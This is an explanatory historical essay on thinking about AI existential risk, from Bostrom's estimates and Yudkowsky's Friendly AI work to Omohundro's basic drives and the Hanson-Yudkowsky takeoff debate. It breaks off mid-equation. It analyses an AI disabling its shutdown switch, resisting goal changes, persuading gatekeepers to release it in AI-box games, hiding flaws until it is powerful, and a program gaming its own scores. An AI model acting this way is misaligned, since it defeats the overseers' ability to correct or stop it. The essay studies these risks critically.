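The indirect way relies on general features of the world. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be very improbable. Hanson called this step the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of us, our prospects are terrible. But Bostrom thought it could easily lie behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, and concluded that we couldn't learn much from the argument. He also considered the "doomsday argument", which holds that we are more likely to find ourselves this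 early in human history if not many people come after us. He thought it was a mistake to apply that argument to our actual case.

Bostrom's simulation argument holds that people who don't believe they live in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman or that almost no posthuman civilisation runs many simulations of its ancestors. He found this result pessimistic, but posthumans might choose not to run simulations because they think it wrong, which would not be a disaster. He called the psychological evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. Bostrom thought that the indirect arguments together added important constraints to the direct estimates, but he said he had no room for the details. Individually, they give little support to any particular number, so the 25% figure seems to rest mainly on his judgement about new technology.

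Bostrom's 25% estimate also has no date. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 25% in about 290 years, while reaching 25% this century would take a much higher annual risk. In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference gave probabilities by a set date for a similar list of risks. Bostrom was estimating the chance that humanity never creates a good posthuman world, so someone who thinks such a world is impossible would have to put the figure near 100% even if they expected nothing terrible to happen. He added that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake, so little of his practical advice depends on the exact number.

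### Choosing the order of inventions

Bostrom agreed with Joy that some technologies were extremely dangerous but doubted that anyone could ban them reliably. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on replicators could kill everyone. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Under this approach, vaccines and sensors should come before engineered diseases, and defences against replicators should come before many countries can build replicators.

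Bostrom applied this to superintelligence and concluded, surprisingly, that it should come early, and in particular before nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and a working defence, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each technology has a 20% chance of causing disaster, but that a superintelligence which turns out well cuts the danger from nanotechnology to 2%.

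- Nanotechnology first: 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% chance of surviving both
- Superintelligence first: 0.80 × 0.98 = 78% chance of surviving both

The order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology arrive makes a large difference if the danger from superintelligence is the same whenever it arrives. Bostrom justified this assumption by saying that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what". But a danger we must face eventually isn't necessarily equally bad at every date. If haste raised the danger from superintelligence from 20% to 35%, the advantage in this example would vanish. People who had more time might also learn how to build the machine safely. Bostrom allowed one exception. If uploading is the safer route to superintelligence, it might be better to have nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

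Bostrom supported severe enforcement when a ban was unavoidable. If laboratories were about to spread the means of building replicators before any defence existed, he thought responsible countries should press the others to accept controls and, as a last resort, attack those that refused. He compared going ahead without regulation to firing nuclear missiles in random directions. His conclusion follows if the forecast is right, but the attackers would have to act before the danger had been demonstrated, and if the forecast were wrong they would have started an unnecessary war.

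Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since extinction is always possible, the worst case is the same whatever we do, and maximin would mean that "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok avoids that, but it treats all okay outcomes alike. A policy that slightly raised the chance of survival and made everyone's life much worse would satisfy the rule. Bostrom recognised that people have other moral aims and did not claim that the rule was absolutely valid.

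### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to show why the rule should carry so much weight. He began with what seems to be an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If the average star could support 10¹⁰ people, colonists could maintain a population of 10²³. Every century of delay therefore costs about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If colonists ran simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be far greater:

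10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations a second ÷ 10¹⁷ for each brain = 10³⁸ lives a century

The 10¹⁷ figure is the upper estimate from Bostrom's own paper on hardware. The smaller, biological figure does not depend on uploading or superintelligence, but it depends on people settling an enormous number of stars.

Bostrom then pointed out that extinction loses the whole future, while delay loses only a little of it. One can work out the difference from his biological figure. If the colonists had a billion years, or ten million centuries, there would be 10³⁰ lives in all. Suppose that the chance of getting that far is 75%, and that ten years of extra care would raise it to 76%.

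- No delay: 0.75 × 10³⁰ = 7.5 × 10²⁹ expected lives
- Ten years' delay: 0.76 × (10³⁰ − 10²²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁹ expected lives

Waiting gains about 10²⁸ lives and loses fewer than 10²². On these numbers, it would be worth waiting up to 13 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, consistent with Bostrom's "over 10 million years". He concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

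The result depends on counting lives in the far future as heavily as present ones. Bostrom thought his conclusion would survive some forms of discounting, but it does not survive discounting at a constant annual rate. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, the extra percentage point is worth a delay of only about 16 months. The value at stake also depends on the colonists being safe once they have spread out, because a civilisation with a 1% risk of extinction every year lasts about a century on average, however many stars it has settled.

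A more basic objection is that nobody loses anything by never being born. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Bostrom calculated that, on this view, the loss from sudden extinction would be an average of about 40 years of life for each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. He considered that a very large disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would no longer take priority over everything else.

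Bostrom then brought in the singularity, citing Vinge. If it came soon, or if medicine stopped ageing, people already alive might share in the colonisation of space and live for perhaps billions of subjective years. He argued that technological forecasts are too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of this below 1%, and that 1% of an enormous benefit is still enormous. Unreliable forecasts are a good reason not to be certain, but they don't establish a minimum of 1%, and the same argument could support many other extraordinary predictions. A possible singularity also changes his conclusion for people who care only about those already alive. They have to balance safety against speed, because a long delay would mean that most people now living die of old age.

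### Rees and Posner

Others came to worry about extinction without going through Vinge or Kurzweil. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He told Vision magazine, in *Our Fragile Future*, that the book grew out of talks on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. In the book, he gave "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, doubted this because he had more faith in human ingenuity, and The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* called the odds pretty much guesswork. Rees's odds also aren't comparable with Bostrom's 25%, because a collapse from which people recovered in a few centuries would end our present civilisation but wouldn't be an existential disaster.

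Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, worried particularly about engineered viruses and how few people it might take to release one. He imagined millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine. If a million people each had such a button and a one in a million chance of pressing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would press it that year would be about 63%. Rees thought this situation might be too unstable ever to arise, because society could break down under smaller attacks long before then.

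Rees included nanotechnology and superintelligent robots among his threats and wrote of humanity's "posthuman future". In *Our final hour*, the American edition of the book, Rees (2003) compared us to the first creatures that crawled onto land, whose early death would have prevented everything that evolved from them. So he shared Bostrom's interest in what might come after us. But his warning about viruses is just as relevant to someone who hopes that people will never change.

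Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, was even less interested in posthumans. His *Catastrophe* (2004) examined asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner argued that all four deserved more attention and that people could assess them by comparing costs and benefits. A review in Mises Daily mocked him for pricing human extinction at $600 trillion. That is about $100,000 for each person then alive, far less than the millions at which American agencies usually valued a life. Even at that price, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $6 trillion, about half of what the United States produced in 2004. A great deal of spending on such risks can therefore be justified without counting any future people, let alone 10²³.

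The probabilities are harder to estimate. The Harvard Crimson reported that Posner put the expected deaths from a "strangelet" at 600. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of nuclear matter that might form in an accelerator and consume the Earth. With six billion people alive, 600 expected deaths means a chance of one in ten million, and an expected cost of $60 million at the value Posner assigned to human lives. The newspaper asked Harvard physicists whether the calculation was accurate, and they unanimously said no. Bostrom had the same difficulty with most of the risks on his list, and gave no figures for them to avoid false precision.

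Posner and Rees show that the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on wanting to become posthuman. Calling a permanent but comfortable human civilisation a disaster does depend on that wish, as does most of what Bostrom wrote about shrieks and whimpers. His case for worrying about superintelligence depends instead on a forecast that someone will build it and that it could take control. People can accept that forecast and dread the result. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, was disappointed that Posner had said so little about the risks of AI.

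## The Singularity Institute and the case for Friendly AI, 2000 to 2008

Bostrom had referred readers to Yudkowsky for a fuller account of the dangers of badly programmed superintelligence. Yudkowsky was then 22 and had only recently come to see those dangers as serious. As a teenager, he had read a sentence by Vinge about human history reaching "a kind of singularity" and immediately decided how to spend the rest of his life, and for several years he tried to make superintelligence arrive sooner.

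### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, which he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". Its provisional meaning of life was to get to the singularity "as fast as possible". One passage supposes that computers double in speed after every two years of research. Once AIs do the research, each doubling also halves the time they need for the next one:

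2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On this reasoning, speed becomes infinite after four years. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a September 1998 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant this to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He also thought the argument pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence as opposed to speed.

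He also needed a reason to think that superintelligence would be good. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, later reconstructed the argument he had used in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, every outcome has the same value, so it makes no difference what anyone does.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning.
4. People have argued about that meaning for thousands of years, so the question is probably too hard for them.
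5. We should therefore build a superintelligence to answer it.

If *p* is the chance that life has a meaning and *G* is the gain from building the machine in that case, the expected gain is p × G + (1 − p) × 0. The second term is zero only if nothing can matter to people unless it would matter to every possible mind, but most people would rather live even in a meaningless universe. The argument also depends on *G* being positive, which requires that a machine that discovered what was right would do it. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky recalled believing that a superintelligence was "bound to come up with the right answer". He had avoided asking where it would get a method for finding one.

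By September 1998, Yudkowsky no longer assumed that people would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he still expected superintelligences to be ethical, but accepted that they might take people apart "for spare atoms" because it was efficient. He favoured building them anyway. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", and said that the probabilities could vary between 0% and 90% without much affecting his commitment. He did not treat the danger as a reason to stop until about four years later.

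### An institute to build it

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to finish a "seed AI" by 2010, preferably by 2005. It would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it could decide what to do next. He meant 2010 as a deadline, not a forecast, because he thought nanotechnological weapons might otherwise destroy humanity first. He wanted volunteers to write much of the program in public, as they had with the Linux operating system, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for the rest. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade any regulation of AI.

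Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By then Yudkowsky thought that a small private team might be enough. In a notice he sent to the Foresight Institute (*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*), he gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". He also wrote that the institute was analysing Friendly AI and had begun to promote it to other AI projects.

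The institute's tax filings stated its purpose differently over the years:

| From | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and build a community of researchers |
| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technologies |
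| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" |

The institute's founders wanted to build an AI and thought of friendliness as one feature of a good design. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The change can look modest because the institute used the word "Friendly" from the start.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

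Yudkowsky told the story in a series of essays in 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traced his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He was thinking partly of Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably want to live. To cover what he thought was a small gap in a sound theory, he started to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give the AI in case it found none by reasoning alone. *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes Friendly AI at this stage as "a contingency plan".

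The bigger change came from a science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished. In its plot, a physical effect forced a certain event to happen, and therefore also forced whatever had to happen beforehand. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalled comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection. He decided that all three were "optimization processes", which restrict the future to a small range of possible outcomes.

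The new term mattered because an optimisation process need not contain anyone who might wonder whether its goal is wise, which is what people tend to picture when they hear that a machine has a goal. Such a process needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function that scores those results. With a different utility function, the same machinery steers towards a different future. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, turning everything within reach into generic tools such as "computers without programs to run".

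In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated this to late 2002, whereas the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the last step in 2003. He admitted that he wasn't sure of the order of events, or even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. His posts from 1996 and 1998 confirm his starting position, but the explanation for why he changed it rests on his memory alone. The institute launched its own programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, which fits his account, though small organisations cancel projects for many reasons.

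He decided to stop and write no code until he knew how to make the result safe. He wrote that he had finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons for taking a risk. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company DeepMind, objected in the comments that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

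The reply is correct, but it doesn't resolve Legg's difficulty. Yudkowsky's restraint only kept Yudkowsky himself from building a dangerous machine, and by his own account he hadn't known how to build one. To make much difference, he had to persuade other people.

### Goals that programmers can correct

His first technical proposal came before the change of late 2002. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work of June 2001, analysed how AI and human psychology were likely to differ. In his view, people resent their masters because evolution made them that way, and a designed mind would have no such feelings unless somebody put them there. He did not want programmers to act as jailers. He wanted the machine to regard their corrections as help, and the design had three main parts:

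- The machine values only one thing for its own sake, which is Friendliness. It values everything else, including its own survival, as a means to that.
- It treats its description of Friendliness as a guess about something outside itself. What programmers tell it is evidence, and may improve the guess.
- It considers why the programmers wrote what they did, so that it can recognise a mistake. A typing error shouldn't become a moral principle.

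To see how this would work, suppose that the machine is 70% sure that Friendliness allows it to treat sick people against their will, and 30% sure that it needs their consent. A programmer objects to a forced treatment. If programmers are nine times as likely to object when consent really is necessary, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.3 × 9) / (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 79%

as the new probability that it needs consent. The machine changes its plan, and nobody has had to overpower it. But suppose it had started out 99.9% sure that forced treatment was fine. The same objection would leave it more than 99% sure, and it would carry on. The design keeps a machine open to correction only while the machine is uncertain, and only if its builders have correctly specified what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky later advised readers to assume that a different person with the same name had written everything he published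 in 2001 or earlier.

### What people would want if they knew more

The 2001 design did not settle what Friendliness was. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considered giving an AI the principle "Do what I want." But a powerful machine could satisfy this principle by changing what the person wants. A better instruction would somehow have to refer to wishes that the machine couldn't tamper with.

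*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which Yudkowsky published in 2004, divided the problem of Friendly AI into three parts: keeping a goal stable while a machine rewrites itself, choosing something good for the machine to do, and finding a framework for goals that doesn't lead to human extinction by default. He thought the third part was the hardest. He considered the first relatively straightforward in theory, but the institute's researchers later spent years on it. To illustrate the third, he described a machine whose users press a reward button when it pleases them, and which ends up filling the solar system with ever larger records of its reward.

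Yudkowsky distinguished a person's "volition" from their decisions. Someone who wants a diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will decide to take box A, but in an obvious sense they want box B, where the diamond is. His machine would apply this distinction to everybody, on a much larger scale. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and would act only where those wishes agreed.

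The machine would also track three ways this could go wrong. Its prediction of a person's wishes might be uncertain, the wishes might contradict one another, or they might be so far from the person's present views that nobody could explain the result to that person. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to require more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow outcome than to rule one out.

He had many reservations about the proposal. He called it an "initial dynamic", to be run first and then replaced with whatever people turned out to prefer, and he accepted that it might have to shut itself down. He considered letting one person review the outcome and veto it, but not change it. He worried that people would enjoy arguing about whose wishes should count and neglect the technical work. He also joked that the paper would be out of date within weeks, and he did come to consider it obsolete almost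 immediately.

Nobody can test whether people who knew more would agree. The programmers also still have to decide who counts, how to treat children and animals, and what it means for someone to become more like the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky wanted to stop a small group from imposing its values on everyone else, but these choices would still impose some of the programmers' values.

### The argument of 2008

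Yudkowsky wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited and published in 2008. Its central argument has four premises:

1. The space of possible minds is enormous, and human minds occupy a tiny part of it.
2. Few of the goals such minds could have would lead to a future that people value.
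3. Greater intelligence brings the power to achieve one's goals.
4. The first machine with that power may leave no chance to correct a mistake.

Therefore, unless its builders know in advance how to give a machine the right goals, the outcome will probably be a disaster.

The first premise is mainly a warning against treating AIs as people. Almost all our experience of intelligence comes from humans, so we barely notice what humans have in common. Anthropologists, for example, don't report that a new tribe's members eat, breathe and tell stories, because everyone expects that. Yudkowsky used the premise against both optimists and pessimists. He wrote that a superintelligence could build giant cheesecakes, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because the superintelligence would also need a motive to build them.

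Bostrom later called the underlying idea the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He allowed for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Some critics reply that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also see that some aims aren't worth pursuing. But knowing where a desire came from doesn't make anyone adopt its purpose. People know that evolution shaped sexual desire to produce children, and they use contraception anyway. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky wrote that hoping every AI must reach the right morality by itself was an even worse failure than trying to program one great moral principle.

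For the second premise, Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong aim, for instance by building in their favourite political system. A machine can correct a factual error in its programming through observation, but observations do not contradict a goal in the same way. If Charles Babbage's contemporaries had all believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, an AI they built could still have learned otherwise.

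In a technical failure, the builders choose a good aim but the machine learns a different one. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had suggested training machines to value human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the solar system with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence will recognise expressions more accurately than people do and "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason".

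Hibbard was right that the example depends on a crude classifier. But recognising existing faces is easier than scoring objects correctly when a machine is searching for whatever scores highest. The training examples don't determine how to classify objects that nobody has made yet, and a very capable machine could make many of them. A better classifier would make the failure less absurd, but it wouldn't guarantee that the highest-scoring object is a happy person.

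Yudkowsky defended the third premise by pointing out that people dominate stronger animals through intelligence. He imagined a machine that starts with only an internet connection, works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and persuades or pays somebody to mix them as the first step towards nanotechnology.

He had also tested the part about persuasion by playing an imprisoned AI in text conversations with another person, the gatekeeper, who tried not to release it. Timelines records three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper let him out in all three. He later said that he had lost two others, and he kept the conversations secret. The games support Vinge's suspicion that people would be bad at keeping an AI confined, but readers can't check what worked, and releasing a player in a game is much less serious than releasing a real AI.

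The fourth premise depends on how quickly the machine becomes powerful, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length later in 2008. If several years pass between the first worrying signs and the point of no return, people can learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky feared that a flawed machine might behave well while it was weak and misbehave only once it had new options, so that testing wouldn't reveal the flaw.

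The argument's weakest step is from the first two premises to the conclusion. If most possible minds are bad, a good one won't arise by luck, but developers might still build one deliberately, just as builders reliably produce houses even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. The argument therefore also needs the claim that AI developers don't know how to aim for good minds, which was true in 2008.

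### Paperclips and the basic drives

A goal that sounds harmless can still be a bad one to give a superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, then increasing amounts of space, into paperclip factories. The example resembles one he gave in 2002, in which a machine takes over the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, but the paperclip version caught on, perhaps because paperclips so obviously don't justify the destruction.

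In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that many different goals would lead advanced AIs to behave in the same ways. They would tend to improve themselves, become more rational, protect their goals from change, avoid fooling themselves about their success, preserve their own existence, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

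Self-protection shows how the argument works. Suppose that a machine expects to make ten million more paperclips if it keeps running, and thinks there is a 5% chance that its owners will switch it off. The switch then costs it 500,000 expected paperclips. In general, disabling the switch is worthwhile if

q × N > c

where *q* is the chance of a shutdown, *N* is what the machine would otherwise achieve, and *c* is the cost of resisting. Nothing in this depends on paperclips. If *N* counts cured patients, the machine has the same reason to disable the switch. It needs no fear of death, and it would accept a shutdown that served its goal.

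Matter and energy are also useful for nearly any goal. Even a machine whose goal is to make exactly a hundred paperclips might use any spare resources to recount them, because there is always some chance that it miscounted. Yudkowsky made this point in the 2008 chapter when he wrote of an AI that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

A machine also has reason to keep its present goal. If its goal is to make paperclips, it can predict that it would make fewer paperclips after a change to making staples, so it will resist the change. Omohundro listed exceptions, such as a machine that has preferences about its own goals, or one that can gain something from other agents by visibly changing its goals.

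Omohundro's case for a drive against self-deception drew partly on experience with Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Eurisko scored its own rules, and one rule got a high score by finding successful rules and listing itself as one of their creators. Omohundro thought that a machine that understood its real goal would guard against this kind of cheating. Yudkowsky had praised Eurisko in *The Plan to Singularity* as the best existing example of a seed AI.

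All of this assumes that the machine weighs outcomes consistently and looks far enough ahead. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would move in that direction, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can keep paying to swap one for another and end up where they began. That gives a system some reason to become consistent, but not necessarily in every respect. A machine with a small, short task may also have little use for extra resources such as a new power station. Designers can also try to make *N* irrelevant by giving the machine a goal that includes obeying its owners. Friendly AI was supposed to address whether they know how to do this.

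### Which parts need a date

On its website in 2004, the institute said it expected technology to produce smarter-than-human minds "in the next few years or decades" (*[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004)). Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relies on a much weaker assumption.

| Claim | Does it need a date? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Possible minds and goals vary enormously | No | Whether intelligence and goals can come apart |
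| Few goals are good for people | No | How precisely a goal has to match human values |
| Many goals lead to self-protection and acquiring resources | No | Whether the machine plans ahead consistently |
| A first failure may be final | No | How fast the machine gains power once it exists |
| People should work on the problem now | Yes | Time left, compared with the time the work needs |
| AI must arrive before nanotechnology | Yes | When each of them would be ready |

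The fifth claim depends on how the time left before superintelligence compares with the time the safety work takes. If superintelligence is 50 years away and the work takes 30, researchers can wait 20 years before they start. If it is 20 years away, they are already ten years late. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know either number, and this uncertainty is a reason to start early, because starting too late could be fatal, while starting too soon wastes some money. Only the last claim needed a deadline like 2010, and Yudkowsky had given up the plan that relied on it.

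### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel had an unusual position from which to criticise the institute. He was its director of research from 2007 to 2010, and the institute had helped to pay for OpenCog, his project to build general AI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published in October 2010, he objected to the belief that anyone who built advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably destroy humanity. He complained that nobody had set out the argument rigorously, so he reconstructed it himself and replied:

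- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably be dangerous, but nobody is going to draw one at random. Developers would build AIs for human purposes and teach them among people.
- Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries without collapsing, so an AI with roughly human values might be good enough.
- A sudden leap from human-level AI to superintelligence was possible, but he expected researchers to have time to study less capable systems first.
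- A proof of safety was probably out of reach, and a useful theory would have to come from experiments with real AIs.

His first point shows that counting possible minds is different from predicting which ones engineers will build. His second is less convincing, because the values that survived all those changes belonged to creatures who had much the same brains, depended on one another and could not rewrite themselves.

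Readers discussed the essay at length online. One replied that a danger doesn't have to be "very probable" to justify caution. A 1% chance of killing the roughly 6.9 billion people then alive amounts to 69 million expected deaths. Another reader thought that even 1% was a hundred to a thousand times too high, which would still leave between 69,000 and 690,000 expected deaths, and added that he was not particularly attached to a human future. A third argued that Goertzel had overlooked small seed AIs that improve themselves very quickly and would outpace patiently educated machines, so the care Goertzel took with his own might not decide the outcome.

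Goertzel's strongest point was that experiments with weak systems can teach researchers a great deal, while Yudkowsky's approach gave them little to test. But if a machine can behave well until it becomes powerful, experiments on weak machines leave out the case that matters most. How much they leave out again depends on the speed of the takeoff.

### Yudkowsky's position in 2025

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided the builders use anything like present methods. They argue that companies grow modern AIs through training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the AIs' goals directly, and those goals may only loosely resemble the training targets. They think the outcome is much easier to predict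 than the date, and they give no year.

They want governments to agree to a worldwide halt and to enforce it, if necessary, with military action against data centres. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had named Australia and China as places to move the work if American laws hindered it.

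## The dispute over a sudden takeoff, from 2008

Yudkowsky's warning that a first failure might be final depends on how widely a takeoff is shared as well as how fast it is. In a fast but shared takeoff, thousands of firms and several governments would have similar machines at every stage. In a local one, a single project would get far ahead of everyone else. People would have the least chance to correct a mistake if the takeoff were both fast and local. Hanson expected growth as fast as almost anyone did, but still thought Yudkowsky was wrong.

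### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe two million years of world output as a few long periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth. He used 54 estimates of output, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. The older estimates are based on population, because people lived near subsistence for most of history and output roughly followed their number. His preferred version has three modes, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one for comparison.

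| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 times |

Hanson assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by a similar factor. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the three factors gives roughly 2.2, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which match his figures apart from rounding. He expected the change within the next century, though his sample dates ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120.

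The narrow range comes largely from Hanson's choice of formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and gives doubling times between about two and a half weeks and four years. His June 1998 post *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years. One of the three factors compares an economy with the size of animals' heads.

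One can now check the last row of the table. In Hanson's formula, the growth rate is the average of the old and new modes' rates when the new mode catches up with the old one, so the world economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020. In fact it grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. Repeating the calculation with a doubling time of 23 years for industry gives a doubling time of between five weeks and seven months for the next mode. This forecast is much less precise than the original, but about as startling.

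Hanson also tested his models on data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. Both did better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, 2004 in his data. He mentioned an infamous earlier attempt from 1960, in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

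Each mode in this history involves the whole economy. A new way of producing things grows inside the old economy, and its methods spread until it dominates. Hanson saw no reason to expect a single AI project to take over the world, since no single farm or factory had done so.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog, and again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own capabilities. The posts of Yudkowsky and Hanson run to hundreds of pages, and Yudkowsky's case goes roughly like this:

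1. Evolution made human brains, and brains made science, but scientists could not use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. Knowledge accumulated while the designer stayed the same.
2. An AI that can rewrite its own program closes that loop.
3. Modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet chimpanzees have no science at all.
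4. A project that crosses the threshold first could therefore pass the rest of the world before anyone managed to copy it.

He compared the threshold to the one in a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more, and grows by itself if each sets off slightly more than one.

Hanson thought that feedback of this kind was common and had never had such a result. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Their ideas spread to everybody's computers, but the team did not take over anything. Cities also feed their own growth, because each newcomer makes a city more attractive to the next, but no city has absorbed all the others. Hanson suspected people of dreaming about self-sufficiency. Real producers buy nearly everything they use from somebody else, and a lone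 project would have to match the rest of the world's inventions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the long progression from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which different people supplied each step.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's project to type common sense into a computer one fact at a time, because he thought a mind's power came mostly from knowing many things. If so, nobody would get far ahead through a single insight, and projects could gain by trading what they know. Yudkowsky thought that the basic design mattered far more, and that a small team might find a better one.

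Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". They sped up a small part of the team's work, while the brains that did the rest stayed the same. The same reply works for cities, which can't grow faster than people move or have children. Hanson's examples are all feedback loops that include people, and Yudkowsky was asking what happens when a loop no longer includes them.

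But that left Yudkowsky with very little evidence of his own. His best example was the evolution of the human brain, which took millions of years. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees also comes from culture. People build up culture by copying one another, which is the kind of growth Hanson described.

### A model of the returns to intelligence

A more general form of an equation that Kurzweil rejected shows what Hanson and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about. Let *I* be an AI's ability to improve AI, starting at 1, and suppose that

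dI/dt = k × I^a

Here *k* sets the initial pace and *a* describes the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a better machine improves itself. Unless *a* is exactly 1, the solution is

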